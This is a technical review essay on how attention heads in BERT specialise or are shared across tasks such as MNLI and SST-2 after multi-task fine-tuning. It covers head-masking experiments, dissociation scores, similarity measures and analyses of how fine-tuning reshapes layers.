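In 2023, Li and colleagues took a BERT trained on several tasks at once, removed the heads that mattered most for sentiment, and checked how performance on inference changed. This measures how much performance on one task drops when the model loses another task's heads, which counting shared heads can't establish.

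### One encoder, up to five tasks

Li and colleagues trained one BERT-base encoder on five datasets together (MNLI, QQP, QNLI, AG News and SST-2) and others on each of the ten possible pairs, with a separate output layer for each task. Training lasted five epochs, and larger datasets supplied proportionally more of the batches. They ran each experiment with three seeds and reported the averages.

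After training, they calculated every head's sensitivity score on each task's training data. They then masked the top 30% of heads for one task, 43 of the 144, and measured accuracy on every task without retraining. As a control, they masked a random 30%. These are the accuracies of the five-task model, in per cent:

| Heads removed | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
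| None | 83.91 | 87.64 | 90.26 | 94.50 | 92.05 |
| Random 30% | 80.68 | 85.42 | 85.05 | 93.65 | 91.23 |
| Top 30% for MNLI | 58.23 | 71.52 | 61.39 | 91.99 | 85.32 |
| Top 30% for QQP | 62.54 | 69.43 | 60.80 | 91.54 | 85.13 |
| Top 30% for QNLI | 59.29 | 70.96 | 57.50 | 91.88 | 86.35 |
| Top 30% for AG News | 65.88 | 76.28 | 69.35 | 80.01 | 85.09 |
| Top 30% for SST-2 | 69.50 | 77.40 | 73.96 | 86.51 | 82.45 |

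Removing a task's own top heads lowers its score the most, but MNLI and SST-2 also depend on each other's top heads. Removing SST-2's heads lowers the MNLI score by 14.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for random heads. Removing MNLI's heads lowers the SST-2 score by 6.7 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

### The dissociation score

Li and colleagues measure how separable two tasks are with a dissociation score. For task A, it is the accuracy left after removing task B's heads, minus the accuracy left after removing A's own heads, as a share of the intact model's accuracy:

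$$D_A = \frac{P_A(\text{without B's heads}) - P_A(\text{without A's heads})}{P_A(\text{all heads})}$$

For MNLI, with SST-2 as the other task, this is (69.50 − 58.23) / 83.91, or 13.4%. For SST-2, with MNLI as the other task, it is (85.32 − 82.45) / 92.05, or 3.1%. The average for the pair is 8.3%.

Li and colleagues call the result a double dissociation when both scores are positive. The term comes from neuropsychology, where in the clearest cases one patient has lost only ability A and another only ability B, which suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. BERT's tasks are much less separate, since removing SST-2's heads lowers accuracy on MNLI more than half as much as removing MNLI's own heads.

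All ten task pairs had two positive scores after fine-tuning, in BERT-base and in six other pre-trained models. The sign alone is weak evidence of specialisation, because if sensitivity scores predict damage at all, MNLI performance should drop less when some of its top heads are kept and lower-ranked heads are removed instead. Positive scores mainly confirm that the importance scores work and that the tasks' rankings differ.

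The size of the score is more informative. Li and colleagues consider specialisation distinct when a pair's average reaches 10%. When BERT-base was trained on only the two tasks in a pair, four of the ten pairs reached this threshold: AG News with each of the three sentence-pair tasks, and QNLI with SST-2. MNLI (inference) and SST-2 (sentiment) fell short, averaging 7.0% in two-task training and 8.3% in the five-task model.

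Li and colleagues also trained BERT on pairs of tasks with its encoder frozen, so that only the output layers learned. The average score across the ten pairs was about 2.5%, compared with 8.8% after normal fine-tuning. For MNLI and SST-2, the scores with the frozen encoder were 3.27% and 1.20%. Most of the separation therefore seems to develop during fine-tuning, although a frozen BERT is also less accurate on these tasks and so has less accuracy to lose.

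### Thirty shared heads and thirteen that differ

In the five-task model, MNLI and SST-2 share about 30 of their top 43 heads (69%), compared with 30% expected by chance.

Two tasks can share most of their important heads and still be separable because the dissociation score depends on the heads that differ. MNLI's set and SST-2's set have 30 heads in common, and each has 13 that the other lacks. Removing either set takes out the 30 shared heads, so comparing the two removals measures the effect of the heads that differ. MNLI scores 58.23% when its own set is removed and 69.50% when SST-2's set is removed. The dissociation score gives almost no information about how much either task relies on the shared heads.

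It may also overstate how much the other 13 heads contribute in the intact model. In the toy model with two redundant heads, masking one had no effect until the other was masked too. Here the 30 shared heads are already masked, so the remaining heads may matter more. Masking the 30 shared heads alone, and each group of 13 alone, would separate these effects.

The next table gives the overlap and both dissociation scores for every pair of tasks in the five-task model. The scores are averages over seeds, so they can differ slightly from scores calculated from the average accuracies above.

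| Tasks | Top heads in common | Dissociation score, first task | Dissociation score, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI and QNLI | 84% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| MNLI and QQP | 81% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| QQP and QNLI | 78% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| MNLI and SST-2 | 69% | 13.5% | 3.1% |
| AG News and SST-2 | 64% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| QQP and AG News | 64% | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| QQP and SST-2 | 63% | 9.1% | 2.9% |
| QNLI and AG News | 62% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
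| QNLI and SST-2 | 62% | 18.2% | 4.2% |
| MNLI and AG News | 58% | 9.2% | 12.7% |

The three sentence-pair tasks share 78% to 84% of their top heads with one another. AG News and SST-2 share 64%, close to the 63% average for a single-sentence task and a sentence-pair task. So the sentence-pair tasks seem to have a group of heads in common, but the single-sentence tasks don't have a comparable group of their own. MNLI and SST-2 have the highest overlap of the six mixed pairs and were also the main exception in the pruning study.

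Task pairs that share more heads tend to be harder to separate. Across the ten pairs, the correlation between overlap and average dissociation score is about −0.81. But overlap alone isn't enough to predict the score. AG News shares about the same proportion of heads with SST-2 as with QNLI, yet the average dissociation score is 4.9% with SST-2 and 12.8% with QNLI.

The 69% overlap probably wouldn't hold for MNLI and SST-2 models fine-tuned separately, because accidents of a single training run can affect both tasks' scores. Li and colleagues could check this with the models they already have, by comparing MNLI's top heads under one seed with SST-2's under another. Clustering by layer may also raise the overlap. The number of top heads per layer rises up to layer 4 and then falls, and their head-importance formula doesn't put the layers on a common scale.

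### Why inference loses more than sentiment

In the model trained only on MNLI and SST-2, the dissociation score was 13.81% for MNLI and 0.21% for SST-2. SST-2 did almost as badly without MNLI's top heads as without its own. These scores are good evidence that inference relies on some heads that sentiment needs less, but hardly any evidence of the reverse.

SST-2's dissociation score is lower partly because removing its own heads reduces its accuracy less. A task's score can't exceed that loss unless removing the other task's heads improves accuracy. In the five-task model, the limit is 30.6% for MNLI and 10.4% for SST-2. MNLI's score of 13.4% is 44% of its limit, and SST-2's score of 3.1% is 30% of its limit. The two tasks are much closer on this scale than in their original scores.

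The amount of training data is a less likely explanation. MNLI has almost six times as many examples as SST-2, so it had more influence on the shared heads. But MNLI has more than three times as many examples as AG News, and AG News has the higher score in that pair (16.26% to MNLI's 11.36%). QNLI and SST-2 are closer in size, yet their scores are 32.87% and 3.28%.

SST-2's low scores fit Li and colleagues' observation that tasks with two texts depend more on attention than tasks with one. The random removals support this, since removing 30% of heads lowered performance by between 2.2 and 5.2 points on the three sentence-pair tasks and by less than one point on each of the two single-sentence tasks.

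They also cite earlier work on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) replaced these networks' learned attention weights with equal weights during both training and testing. Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and by 0.1 on AG News. On MNLI it fell by 26.6 points to 34.5%, close to chance.

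The design of those networks explains the collapse on MNLI. Their classifier received a weighted average of the first text's words, and the second text affected only the weights. With equal weights, the classifier had no information about the hypothesis, so it could only guess. In the single-text networks, the classifier still received an average of every word, which is often enough to tell a good review from a bad one.

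BERT differs from recurrent networks because, even with a single text, the words can affect the CLS token only through attention. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled BERT's attention weights, performance fell substantially on single-text tasks too. Results from recurrent networks are therefore weak evidence about BERT, and the random removals are better evidence. Michel and colleagues' pruning supports the same conclusion as the random removals, since their SST-2 model could lose more heads than their MNLI model.

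### Four measures of task similarity

If similar tasks share more heads, removing one task's heads should hurt a similar task almost as much as it hurts the first. To test this, Li and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that didn't come from the heads. They used four, all from work on predicting which task makes good preparation for another. Luo, Xu and Xiong (2022), in *CogTaskonomy*, had developed two of them and compared them with the other two. Three of the four start by fine-tuning a model on each task and giving all the models the same sentences:

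- Direct Similarity Estimation compares the vectors that two models produce for the same sentence and averages the result over many sentences. Li and colleagues used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia.
- Cognitive Representation Analytics measures how different every pair of sentences looks to one model, which gives a table of distances, and then compares the tables of two models. Two models can use quite different vectors and still count as similar if they group the sentences in the same way.
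- Cognitive-Neural Mapping trains a small network to predict brain activity from a model's sentence vectors, using scans of five people who read the sentences. Two tasks are similar if their models predict the same parts of the brain well.
- The Analytic Hierarchy Process uses transfer itself. It fine-tunes a model on one task and then on another, for every ordered pair of tasks. It records which starting tasks help each target most, and combines these comparisons into a similarity score.

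Li and colleagues found that all four measures of task similarity correlated negatively with the average dissociation score in the five-task model. They emphasise the brain-based measure most, whose correlation they describe as significant. They conclude that the more similar two tasks are, the less the heads specialise.

The similarity measures are fairly weak predictors of transfer. Luo and colleagues tested them on 12 tasks. For each target task, they took the task that a measure rated most similar and checked where it ranked among the 11 possible starting tasks in actual transfer. The average rank would be 1 for a perfect measure and 6 for random picks. With BERT, it was 4.6 for the brain-based measure, 4.4 for the table-of-distances method and 4.8 for direct comparison. The Analytic Hierarchy Process did better, at 2.5, but it already uses transfer results.

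The brain-based measure is more stable, though. Its similarity scores correlated at 0.85 between BERT and TinyBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, compared with 0.36 for the Analytic Hierarchy Process and 0.23 for the table-of-distances method. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Neural and Behavioral Task Taxonomy Method for Transfer Learning*, argue that CogTaskonomy doesn't make full use of the task-related information in its data. Several of them also belong to the group that ran the head-removal experiments.

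All four measures also come from trained models, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Two tasks are "similar" here roughly when fine-tuning on them has similar effects on a model. It would be less surprising if this kind of similarity predicted shared heads than if a purely human judgement of similarity did.

### Ten pairs from five tasks

The correlation is computed from ten pairs of tasks, which aren't independent because each task appears in four of them. Anything peculiar to one task therefore affects four of the ten points. For example, SST-2's dissociation score never exceeds 4.2% in the five-task model, which lowers the average of every pair that includes it.

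A correlation of −0.63 across ten independent points would be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. A fairer test keeps the dissociation scores in place, shuffles the names of the five tasks in the similarity table, and recalculates the correlation. Five names have 120 possible orders, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/120, about 0.008. The correlation could still be significant under this test, but the test uses far less data than ten independent points would provide.

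Input form, meaning whether a task takes one sentence or two, is a bigger problem. In two-task training, the average dissociation score was 12.65% for task pairs that combine a single-sentence task with a sentence-pair task, and 3.02% for task pairs with the same form. In the five-task model, the averages were about 9.9% and 3.5%. A yes-or-no variable for whether both tasks have the same number of texts correlates with the five-task scores at −0.87.

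Any similarity measure that puts MNLI, QQP and QNLI in one group and AG News and SST-2 in another will therefore correlate strongly with dissociation, even if it captures nothing else about the tasks. Five tasks are also too few to establish the effect of form. There are only ten ways to divide them into groups of three and two, so a test that shuffles the groups can't give a p-value below 0.1.

Testing more tasks would help, as would checking whether similarity predicts dissociation among the six mixed pairs alone. Their average dissociation scores in the five-task model range from 6.0% for QQP and SST-2 to 12.8% for QNLI and AG News, so there is variation to predict. The pruning study included more tasks but did not clearly support similarity as a predictor, since MRPC's overlap with QQP, the other paraphrase task, was not unusual.

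### AG News as a sentence-pair task

Li and colleagues tested the effect of input form directly by turning AG News into a task with two texts. In their version, AG-Pair, the model decides whether two news items have the same topic. Half of the 120,000 training pairs share a topic. Every news item appears exactly twice, so the words are as frequent as in the original dataset.

If input form determined dissociation, AG-Pair should be hard to separate from QNLI, which also has two texts, and easy to separate from SST-2. The results in two-task training were:

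| | AG News with QNLI | AG-Pair with QNLI | AG News with SST-2 | AG-Pair with SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News task, all heads | 94.13 | 94.46 | 94.29 | 94.68 |
| News task, without its own top heads | 85.94 | 56.17 | 89.51 | 67.65 |
| News task, without the partner's top heads | 92.44 | 64.52 | 92.32 | 71.80 |
| Partner task, all heads | 91.13 | 90.72 | 92.47 | 92.66 |
| Partner task, without its own top heads | 52.95 | 53.66 | 86.01 | 85.78 |
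| Partner task, without the news task's top heads | 65.04 | 64.85 | 89.76 | 89.33 |
| Average dissociation score | 10.1% | 10.6% | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The average scores hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that task similarity matters more than input form.

The partner tasks give the clearest support for this. Removing AG-Pair's top heads lowered QNLI's accuracy to about 65%, and so did removing AG News's. If AG-Pair, the two-text version, relied on the heads that QNLI uses to compare texts, removing its top heads should have hurt QNLI more.

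AG-Pair, the two-text version of the news task, depends much more on QNLI's top heads than the original does. Without those heads, AG News lost 1.7 points, about a fifth of what it lost without its own top heads, while AG-Pair lost 29.9 points, more than three quarters of what it lost without its own. The dissociation score does not show this difference because it subtracts one loss from the other.

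AG-Pair is also far more sensitive than AG News to losing SST-2's heads, dropping 22.9 points compared with 2.0, so this doesn't mean that it has moved closer to QNLI in particular. Most likely, adding a second text makes a task more sensitive to losing any set of important heads. AG-Pair's larger drops can't be due to lower chance accuracy, which is 50% on AG-Pair and 25% on AG News.

The experiment makes it unlikely that the number of texts alone separates AG News from QNLI. It doesn't establish what separates MNLI from SST-2, because neither of those tasks changed form. AG-Pair is also an unusual sentence-pair task, because a model can solve it by identifying each item's topic and comparing the two, without matching individual words as it would for inference. A closer test for sentiment would pair film reviews and ask whether they have the same sentiment. Counting how many of the new task's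 top heads also rank among MNLI's would add information that the dissociation score leaves out.

### Training only the important heads

Li and colleagues also tried to use the differences between tasks. They trained models jointly on GLUE. For roughly the last tenth of training, each task updated only the attention heads most important to it, while every task continued to update the feed-forward blocks and other parameters.

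This raised the average GLUE test score of the jointly trained BERT-base from 79.8 to 80.6. Across five jointly trained models, the average gain was 0.76 points. The choice of heads seems to matter. On the development data, BERT-base scored 82.64 with ordinary joint training, 82.71 when each task updated a random 30% of heads, and 83.41 when each task updated its top 30%.

The choice of heads mattered less when they transferred the model to IMDB, a new dataset of film reviews, using only four training examples. Accuracy was 72.2% after ordinary joint training, 77.8% when each task was limited to random heads and 80.5% when each was limited to important heads. Limiting each task to random heads was therefore enough to produce most of the gain.

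### The stem cell hypothesis

Shared heads might also cause trouble if tasks need to change the same heads in different ways. *The Stem Cell Hypothesis* (He and Choi, 2021) argues that this happens when BERT learns very different tasks together. It calls the heads that many tasks use "stem cells" because such a head can specialize in any of several tasks but can't be trained to serve all of them well.

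They used five tasks that analyse the words and structure of a sentence: labelling parts of speech, finding names, two kinds of grammatical parsing, and semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom. All five tasks use the same collection of texts, OntoNotes 5, and take one sentence at a time, so differences between the tasks' heads can't come from differences in text source or input form, as they might with GLUE.

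He and Choi gave each head a gate that training could close, and added a penalty for each open gate. The models kept 41% to 53% of their heads, depending on the task, and did about as well as the full models. They then averaged each gate's value over three seeds and correlated the averages between tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.73, for parts of speech and semantic roles, to 0.91, for semantic roles and dependency parsing.

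Runs of the same task with different seeds agreed only somewhat better than different tasks did. He and Choi predicted the gates of one run from the other two and explained between 73% and 90% of the variance, equivalent to correlations of about 0.86 to 0.95. The comparison is rough because averaging over seeds also raises the correlations between tasks. Most of the heads in use were in layers 5 to 8, so some of the agreement may reflect which layers are used rather than which individual heads.

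Joint training scored 0.07 to 0.63 points lower than separate training on all five tasks. When tasks were trained in pairs, none of the ten pairs improved on both tasks. He and Choi attribute this to the tasks competing for the same heads.

Their experiments give stronger evidence that tasks share heads than that tasks compete for them. Joint training could lower accuracy for other reasons, such as an unsuitable learning rate or a poor balance between the tasks' losses, and they didn't vary the amount of sharing while keeping everything else fixed. Giving each task its own copy of the most contested heads would test whether competition is the cause. If it is, most of the lost accuracy should return.

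They also looked for useful heads in BERT before fine-tuning. The best one linked the main word of a sentence to its grammatical root with 96.25% accuracy. They argue that some heads must serve several tasks, because the five tasks together have 203 labels and BERT has only 144 heads. That argument is incomplete, since a head could serve several labels of one task and none of any other.

Sharing can also help. In Li and colleagues' GLUE results, ordinary joint training raised BERT-base's test accuracy on RTE from 66.4% with separate fine-tuning to 76.0%, perhaps because RTE is small and closely resembles MNLI. On CoLA, joint training lowered the score from 52.1 to 49.8. Competition for heads may have caused this drop, and the score rose to 51.6 when training ended by updating only the important heads for each task.

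Micheli, Heinrich and colleagues (2021) report a different outcome in *Structural analysis of an all-purpose question answering model*. Their model learned several question-answering tasks together and matched single-task models in performance, with no strong transfer between tasks. Their importance scores indicated that heads specialised in particular tasks. So joint training doesn't always make tasks compete for the same heads, and whether it does may depend on the tasks and on how they are presented to the model.

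### Whether shared heads predict transfer

If two tasks need the same heads, training on one might help with the other. There is some indirect evidence for this in BERT. The Analytic Hierarchy Process measures task similarity by transfer, and tasks that are more similar by this measure are harder to separate by removing heads. But this evidence comes from the same ten overlapping pairs of tasks, so similarity is again confounded with input form.

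The method used to choose important heads could affect whether they appear to be shared across tasks. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compares heads across several problems in which the correct translation depends on context, such as choosing the right gender. It selects heads either by how much attention they give to the relevant words or by how much modifying them improves accuracy. For gender, the heads chosen by attention overlap heavily between languages, but those chosen by accuracy overlap much less.

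The lower figure fits earlier training results better. For auxiliary verbs, where the overlap was large by both methods, training on one language helped with another. It helped very little with the other problems, and training on one problem didn't help at all with a different one. The paper makes this comparison after the fact and doesn't establish whether the selected heads are the ones that change during training.

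Head overlap alone may predict transfer poorly, as overlap did for Chen and colleagues' masks on individual weights. A direct test would measure head overlap between many pairs of tasks, use it to predict how much each task helps the other, and compare those predictions with ones based only on the amount of training data and the number of texts.

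## What the shared heads do, and how much fine-tuning changes them

In the model that Li and colleagues trained on five tasks, MNLI and SST-2 shared about 30 of their top 43 heads. A head can rank high on both tasks but serve a different function in each, so the next step is to look at what the shared heads attend to. Comparing them with the same heads in BERT before fine-tuning also helps, since two models may share a head only because fine-tuning did not change it much in either.

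### Two heads that match words

In the clearest example, Kovaleva and colleagues found that their RTE and STS-B models both relied on head 1 in layer 4 and head 12 in layer 2. When they inspected these heads' attention by hand on a random set of inputs, both heads put high weights on words that occur in both sentences of a pair.

Matching words is a reasonable strategy for both tasks. If a premise contains nearly every word of a hypothesis, as "The ferry left the island at noon" does for "The ferry left at noon", it is fairly likely to entail the hypothesis. Two sentences that share many words are also likely to be similar in meaning. The strategy can fail, though, as with "The ferry hit the tug" and "The tug hit the ferry", which have the same words but don't entail each other in either direction.

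Each SST-2 example is a single sentence from a film review, so a head can't help there by matching words between two texts. Even so, layer 4, head 1 seems to matter for sentiment. It survived 39 of 40 pruning runs in the study by Prasanna and colleagues, including at least four of the five on SST-2. Kovaleva and colleagues describe the head's attention only on sentence pairs. If the two studies number the heads in the same way, it probably has some other function in single sentences.

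Heads of this kind also occur in other models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes "duplicate token heads", which attend to earlier occurrences of the same token.

The evidence that the two BERT heads serve the same purpose on RTE and STS-B is suggestive. Kovaleva and colleagues call word-by-word comparison the most likely explanation, but they didn't test it, for example by checking whether disabling the heads causes more errors on pairs with many words in common. They also couldn't find a similar explanation for the important heads on their other five tasks. This is a little surprising for MRPC and QQP, where comparing words should help too.

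### Disabling heads on seven tasks

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by making its attention uniform, so that each token in a 20-token input gets 5% of the weight. The head still passes on an average of the value vectors, whereas masking removes its output. A head that mostly contributes an average could therefore look unimportant in this test but important under masking.

On all seven tasks, disabling some heads lowered performance and disabling others raised it. The largest gain from disabling one head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head improved performance on average. Disabling the first layer raised RTE accuracy by 3.2 points. Disabling a layer could lower performance on QNLI and MNLI by up to 0.2 points.

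The 3.2-point gain on RTE is only about nine answers, because the validation set has 277 examples. The largest gain out of 144 heads or 12 layers also tends to overstate the real benefit, because the same examples were used to pick the head or layer and to measure the gain.

Kovaleva and colleagues also found heads with a recognisable function that didn't seem necessary for any of the tasks. They used 473 sentences in which linguists had marked the participants in a situation, such as the person who feels an emotion. In pre-trained BERT, two heads gave unusually high attention to links between the word describing the situation and a participant, such as "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head didn't reduce accuracy on any of the GLUE tasks they tested.

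A head's attention pattern is a poor guide to its importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a translation model in which some heads with clear patterns could be removed, while some with unclear patterns were critical. Prasanna and colleagues also conclude that meaningful attention patterns don't explain the "good" subnetworks left after pruning.

### Assigning roles with a hypothesis test

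Looking at a few attention maps by hand can't show how a role is distributed over 144 heads. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, propose a single score for four roles:

- A local head attends to tokens within about two positions of the current one.
- A syntactic head attends to grammatically related tokens, such as a verb's subject.
- A block head attends to tokens in the same sentence.
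- A delimiter head attends to the CLS and separator tokens.

For each role, they identify the tokens that such a head should attend to, which they call the sieve. The score is

$$\beta = \frac{\text{average attention to tokens in the sieve}}{\text{average attention to all tokens}}$$

Uniform attention gives a score of 1. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the five tokens in a local sieve, and the input has 40 tokens, the score is (0.60 / 5) / (1 / 40) = 4.8.

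Pande and colleagues calculated the scores on 1,000 test inputs per task. They assigned a role to a head if its mean score for that role was significantly above 3 (one-tailed test, 5% level). This guards against assigning a role because a few unusual inputs raised the average. A head could have several roles or none.

In models fine-tuned on MRPC, QQP, SST-2 and QNLI, the test classified an average of 73% of heads as delimiter heads and left only 9% without a role. Between 42% and 89% of the syntactic heads, depending on the task, were also local, because grammatically related words are often close together. Many of the heads labelled syntactic may therefore do little more than attend to neighbouring words.

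The SST-2 model had no block heads, which follows from how they are defined. Each SST-2 input is a single text, so the block sieve covers nearly all of it and the score has to be close to 1. The absence of block heads therefore isn't evidence that fine-tuning on sentiment removed a function.

Block scores are hard to interpret even for sentence pairs. Suppose a head attends only to the current token's own sentence, and the two sentences have *a* and *b* tokens. Each token scores (*a* + *b*)/*a* in the first sentence and (*a* + *b*)/*b* in the second, which averages to 2 whatever the lengths. No head should therefore reach 3 if every token counts equally, yet Pande and colleagues report block heads in all three sentence-pair models. Their calculation must include a step missing from the formula.

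Pande and colleagues' comparison of heads before and after fine-tuning doesn't depend on the threshold. Fine-tuning hardly changed the average scores in the first eight layers. In the last four, delimiter scores fell, mainly because heads attended less to the separator, and block scores rose. They connect this with a hypothesis from *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. On this view, fine-tuning puts some previously inactive heads in the last layers to use.

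The two changes are partly the same change, though. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so attention that no longer goes to the separator must go to other tokens. The block score would rise even if that attention spread evenly over both sentences.

These averages also can't show whether a particular head has the same role in two tasks. Pande and colleagues pre-trained their own BERT, so its heads don't correspond by number to the ones that Kovaleva and colleagues studied.

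### Inference and similarity tasks change grammar scores in opposite directions

Ziyang Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, studied a more specific function using four tasks that all take two texts as input. Differences between the tasks can't come from the number of texts, as they could in most comparisons with SST-2, where each input is a single text.

Constituency grammar divides a sentence into nested phrases. To extract phrases from a head, Luo compared the attention patterns of each pair of neighbouring words, split the sentence where the patterns differed most, and then split each part in the same way. Luo scored the resulting trees against trees drawn by linguists.

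The average score of heads in the upper layers rose after fine-tuning on inference and fell after fine-tuning on similarity. RoBERTa showed the same pattern. The table gives the results for BERT, where the last three columns are for the best head on each measure:

| Model | Type of task | Average in the upper layers | Overall score | Noun phrases found | Prepositional phrases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
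| Pre-trained | None | Starting point | 39.47 | 46.48% | 57.26% |
| QNLI | Inference | Rises | 39.74 | 50.96% | 65.38% |
| MNLI | Inference | Rises | 39.66 | 44.89% | 62.81% |
| QQP | Similarity | Falls | 39.97 | 45.39% | 50.71% |
| STS-B | Similarity | Falls | 39.48 | 44.16% | 56.68% |

Prepositional phrases follow the pattern, but noun phrases don't, because fine-tuning on MNLI lowered their score. The best head's overall score hardly changed. It is also no better than the 39.46 from a trivial rule that always splits off the first word, so no single head has learned much of the grammar as a whole.

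With only four datasets, the split between inference and similarity tasks could be a coincidence. If two datasets picked at random had raised the score and the other two had lowered it, the split would match the two types of task one time in three. It is also doubtful whether QNLI counts as an inference task.

The result still complicates the word-matching example. RTE is an inference task and STS-B is a similarity task, yet both rely on the same two heads in layers 2 and 4. The differences Luo found are in the upper layers, so two tasks could share lower-layer heads while fine-tuning changes their upper layers differently.

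Luo also tested whether the grammar scores are related to importance. Luo ranked the heads within each layer by their scores before fine-tuning, then masked the same number in every layer of the fine-tuned QQP and MNLI models. Accuracy fell faster when the best-scoring heads were masked than when the worst-scoring ones were. With the seven worst masked in every layer, 84 heads in all, QQP accuracy stayed above 80%, more than ten points higher than with the seven best masked.

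So a ranking made before fine-tuning predicts, at least roughly, which heads matter on both a similarity task and an inference task. Differences between layers can't explain this, because Luo removed the same number of heads from every layer. But the trees are so poor that the scores may reflect some other property of the heads. In RoBERTa, removing up to six of the lowest-scoring heads per layer hurt performance on QQP more than removing the highest-scoring ones.

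### Which layers change

*Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020), from the same group as the attribution study, measured how much attention changes during fine-tuning. It used BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, and compared models using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over all the heads in a layer. The divergence is zero when two heads distribute their attention identically and grows as the distributions differ more.

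Fine-tuning on MNLI, MRPC and SST-2 changed attention drastically in the last layers but only slightly in the low and middle layers. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT-base, where the last two layers changed most on every task except QQP.

Hao and colleagues then compared models fine-tuned on different datasets, giving both models in each comparison the same mixture of 200 examples from each dataset:

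| Models compared | Lowest layers (0 to 7) | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI and RTE | Consistent | Still relatively similar |
| MRPC and RTE | Consistent | Less similar |
| MRPC and SST-2 | Consistent | Least similar |

Like the attribution study, this study does not compare MNLI with SST-2. Some of the differences also come from random seeds. Two MNLI models with different seeds diverged in the last layers, as did two SST-2 models, and two MRPC models diverged from about the ninth layer on.

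In another experiment, Hao and colleagues put the pre-trained weights of one layer back into a fine-tuned model. Doing this to any low layer, up to about layer 10, had little effect on the final output vectors. The small changes that fine-tuning makes to a low layer are therefore largely unnecessary, at least when the other layers stay fine-tuned.

Htut, Phang and colleagues, in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019), found that fine-tuning BERT on CoLA and MNLI made no substantial difference to the grammatical relations they could extract from its attention.

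Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, directly compared published BERT-base models fine-tuned on inference (MNLI) with ones fine-tuned on sentiment (SST-2 and two other sets of reviews). They built a tree from each head's attention to show how the parts of a long document fit together, and compared it with trees made by people. The heads whose trees matched best were largely the same in all the models, although the single best head varied. On one collection of documents, the best head scored 33.0 before fine-tuning, 32.6 after SST-2 and 32.4 after MNLI, compared with 23.2 for a network with random weights.

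MNLI and SST-2 models therefore keep at least one function in roughly the same heads. But the documents were much longer than either task's inputs, and Huber and Carenini didn't test whether the models use these heads for classification.

### Inherited from pre-training or reshaped by similar tasks

Fine-tuned models may share important heads because fine-tuning leaves useful heads from the pretrained checkpoint mostly unchanged, or because similar tasks change the same heads in similar ways.

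Inheritance from pre-training is the better explanation for the shared heads in the lower and middle layers, which change little during fine-tuning whatever the task. It probably explains the word-matching heads too, since they are in layers 2 and 4. Pre-training could easily have produced such heads, because one of BERT's pre-training tasks was to recognise consecutive passages, which tend to share words.

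Results without pre-training support the same conclusion. When Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT with random initial weights, it reached 80.5% on SST-2 (92.0% with pre-training) and 61.0% on MNLI (78.6% with pre-training). On their other five tasks, which all compare two texts, it did no better than guessing. So, apart from MNLI, the sentence-pair datasets weren't enough to teach BERT to compare texts from scratch. However, these results reflect the whole network, not only its heads.

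Jo and Myaeng (2020), in *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, argue more directly for inheritance. Before and after fine-tuning on MRPC, STS-B and SST-2, they scored each head by how accurately a simple classifier could do the task using only that head's output at the CLS token. The most useful heads for SST-2 were concentrated at the very top of the network, while those for MRPC were spread across all the layers. STS-B had one group near the top and another in the lowest 25 to 30% of layers, roughly where Kovaleva and colleagues found the word-matching heads.

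Fine-tuning raised the scores but preserved this distribution. Jo and Myaeng conclude that fine-tuning builds on heads that were already good instead of training arbitrary ones. Their plots support a weaker conclusion, that the same layers remain useful. The plots sort the heads in each layer by score, so they could look the same even if a different head had become the best in its layer.

Fine-tuning may well change which head performs a given function. He and Choi looked for the head that best identified each grammatical or semantic label. Some heads did this very well before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on a single task usually improved the best score. But the best heads were no longer in regular locations afterwards, and they suggest that knowledge had moved from some heads to others. If so, matching heads by number could miss a function that two tasks still share. The broader organisation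 seems more stable. *On Attention Redundancy* (2021) reports that heads form similar clusters before and after fine-tuning, regardless of the task.

Reshaping is more plausible in the upper layers. Luo's results fit it, and so does the similarity between the MNLI and RTE models in the last layers of BERT-large. With the settings that Hao and colleagues report, the MNLI model trained for about 18,400 steps, the RTE model for about 390, and the MRPC model for about 1,150 at a lower learning rate. If each dataset moved attention in an unrelated direction, the MNLI model's longer training should have left it further from the RTE model than the MRPC model was, but it was closer. This isn't conclusive, because each pair of models saw different examples and MRPC models vary a lot between seeds.

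### What a comparison with the checkpoint would show

Testing individual heads would require the attention of the checkpoint and of several fine-tuned models on identical inputs. For the two word-matching heads, the explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | If RTE and STS-B inherited the heads | If they reshaped the heads alike |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the heads in the checkpoint | They already match words | They match words weakly or not at all |
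| Put the heads' pre-trained weights back into the fine-tuned models | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls |
| Compare how the two tasks changed the heads | Changes are small or unrelated | Changes are similar, and more so than for an unrelated task |

Restoring a head's pre-trained weights is the most informative of these, because it tests whether the model's performance depends on the changes made in fine-tuning. Researchers could also move a head from the RTE model into the STS-B model. If fine-tuning changed the head in the same way for both tasks, this should hurt performance less than restoring the pre-trained weights.

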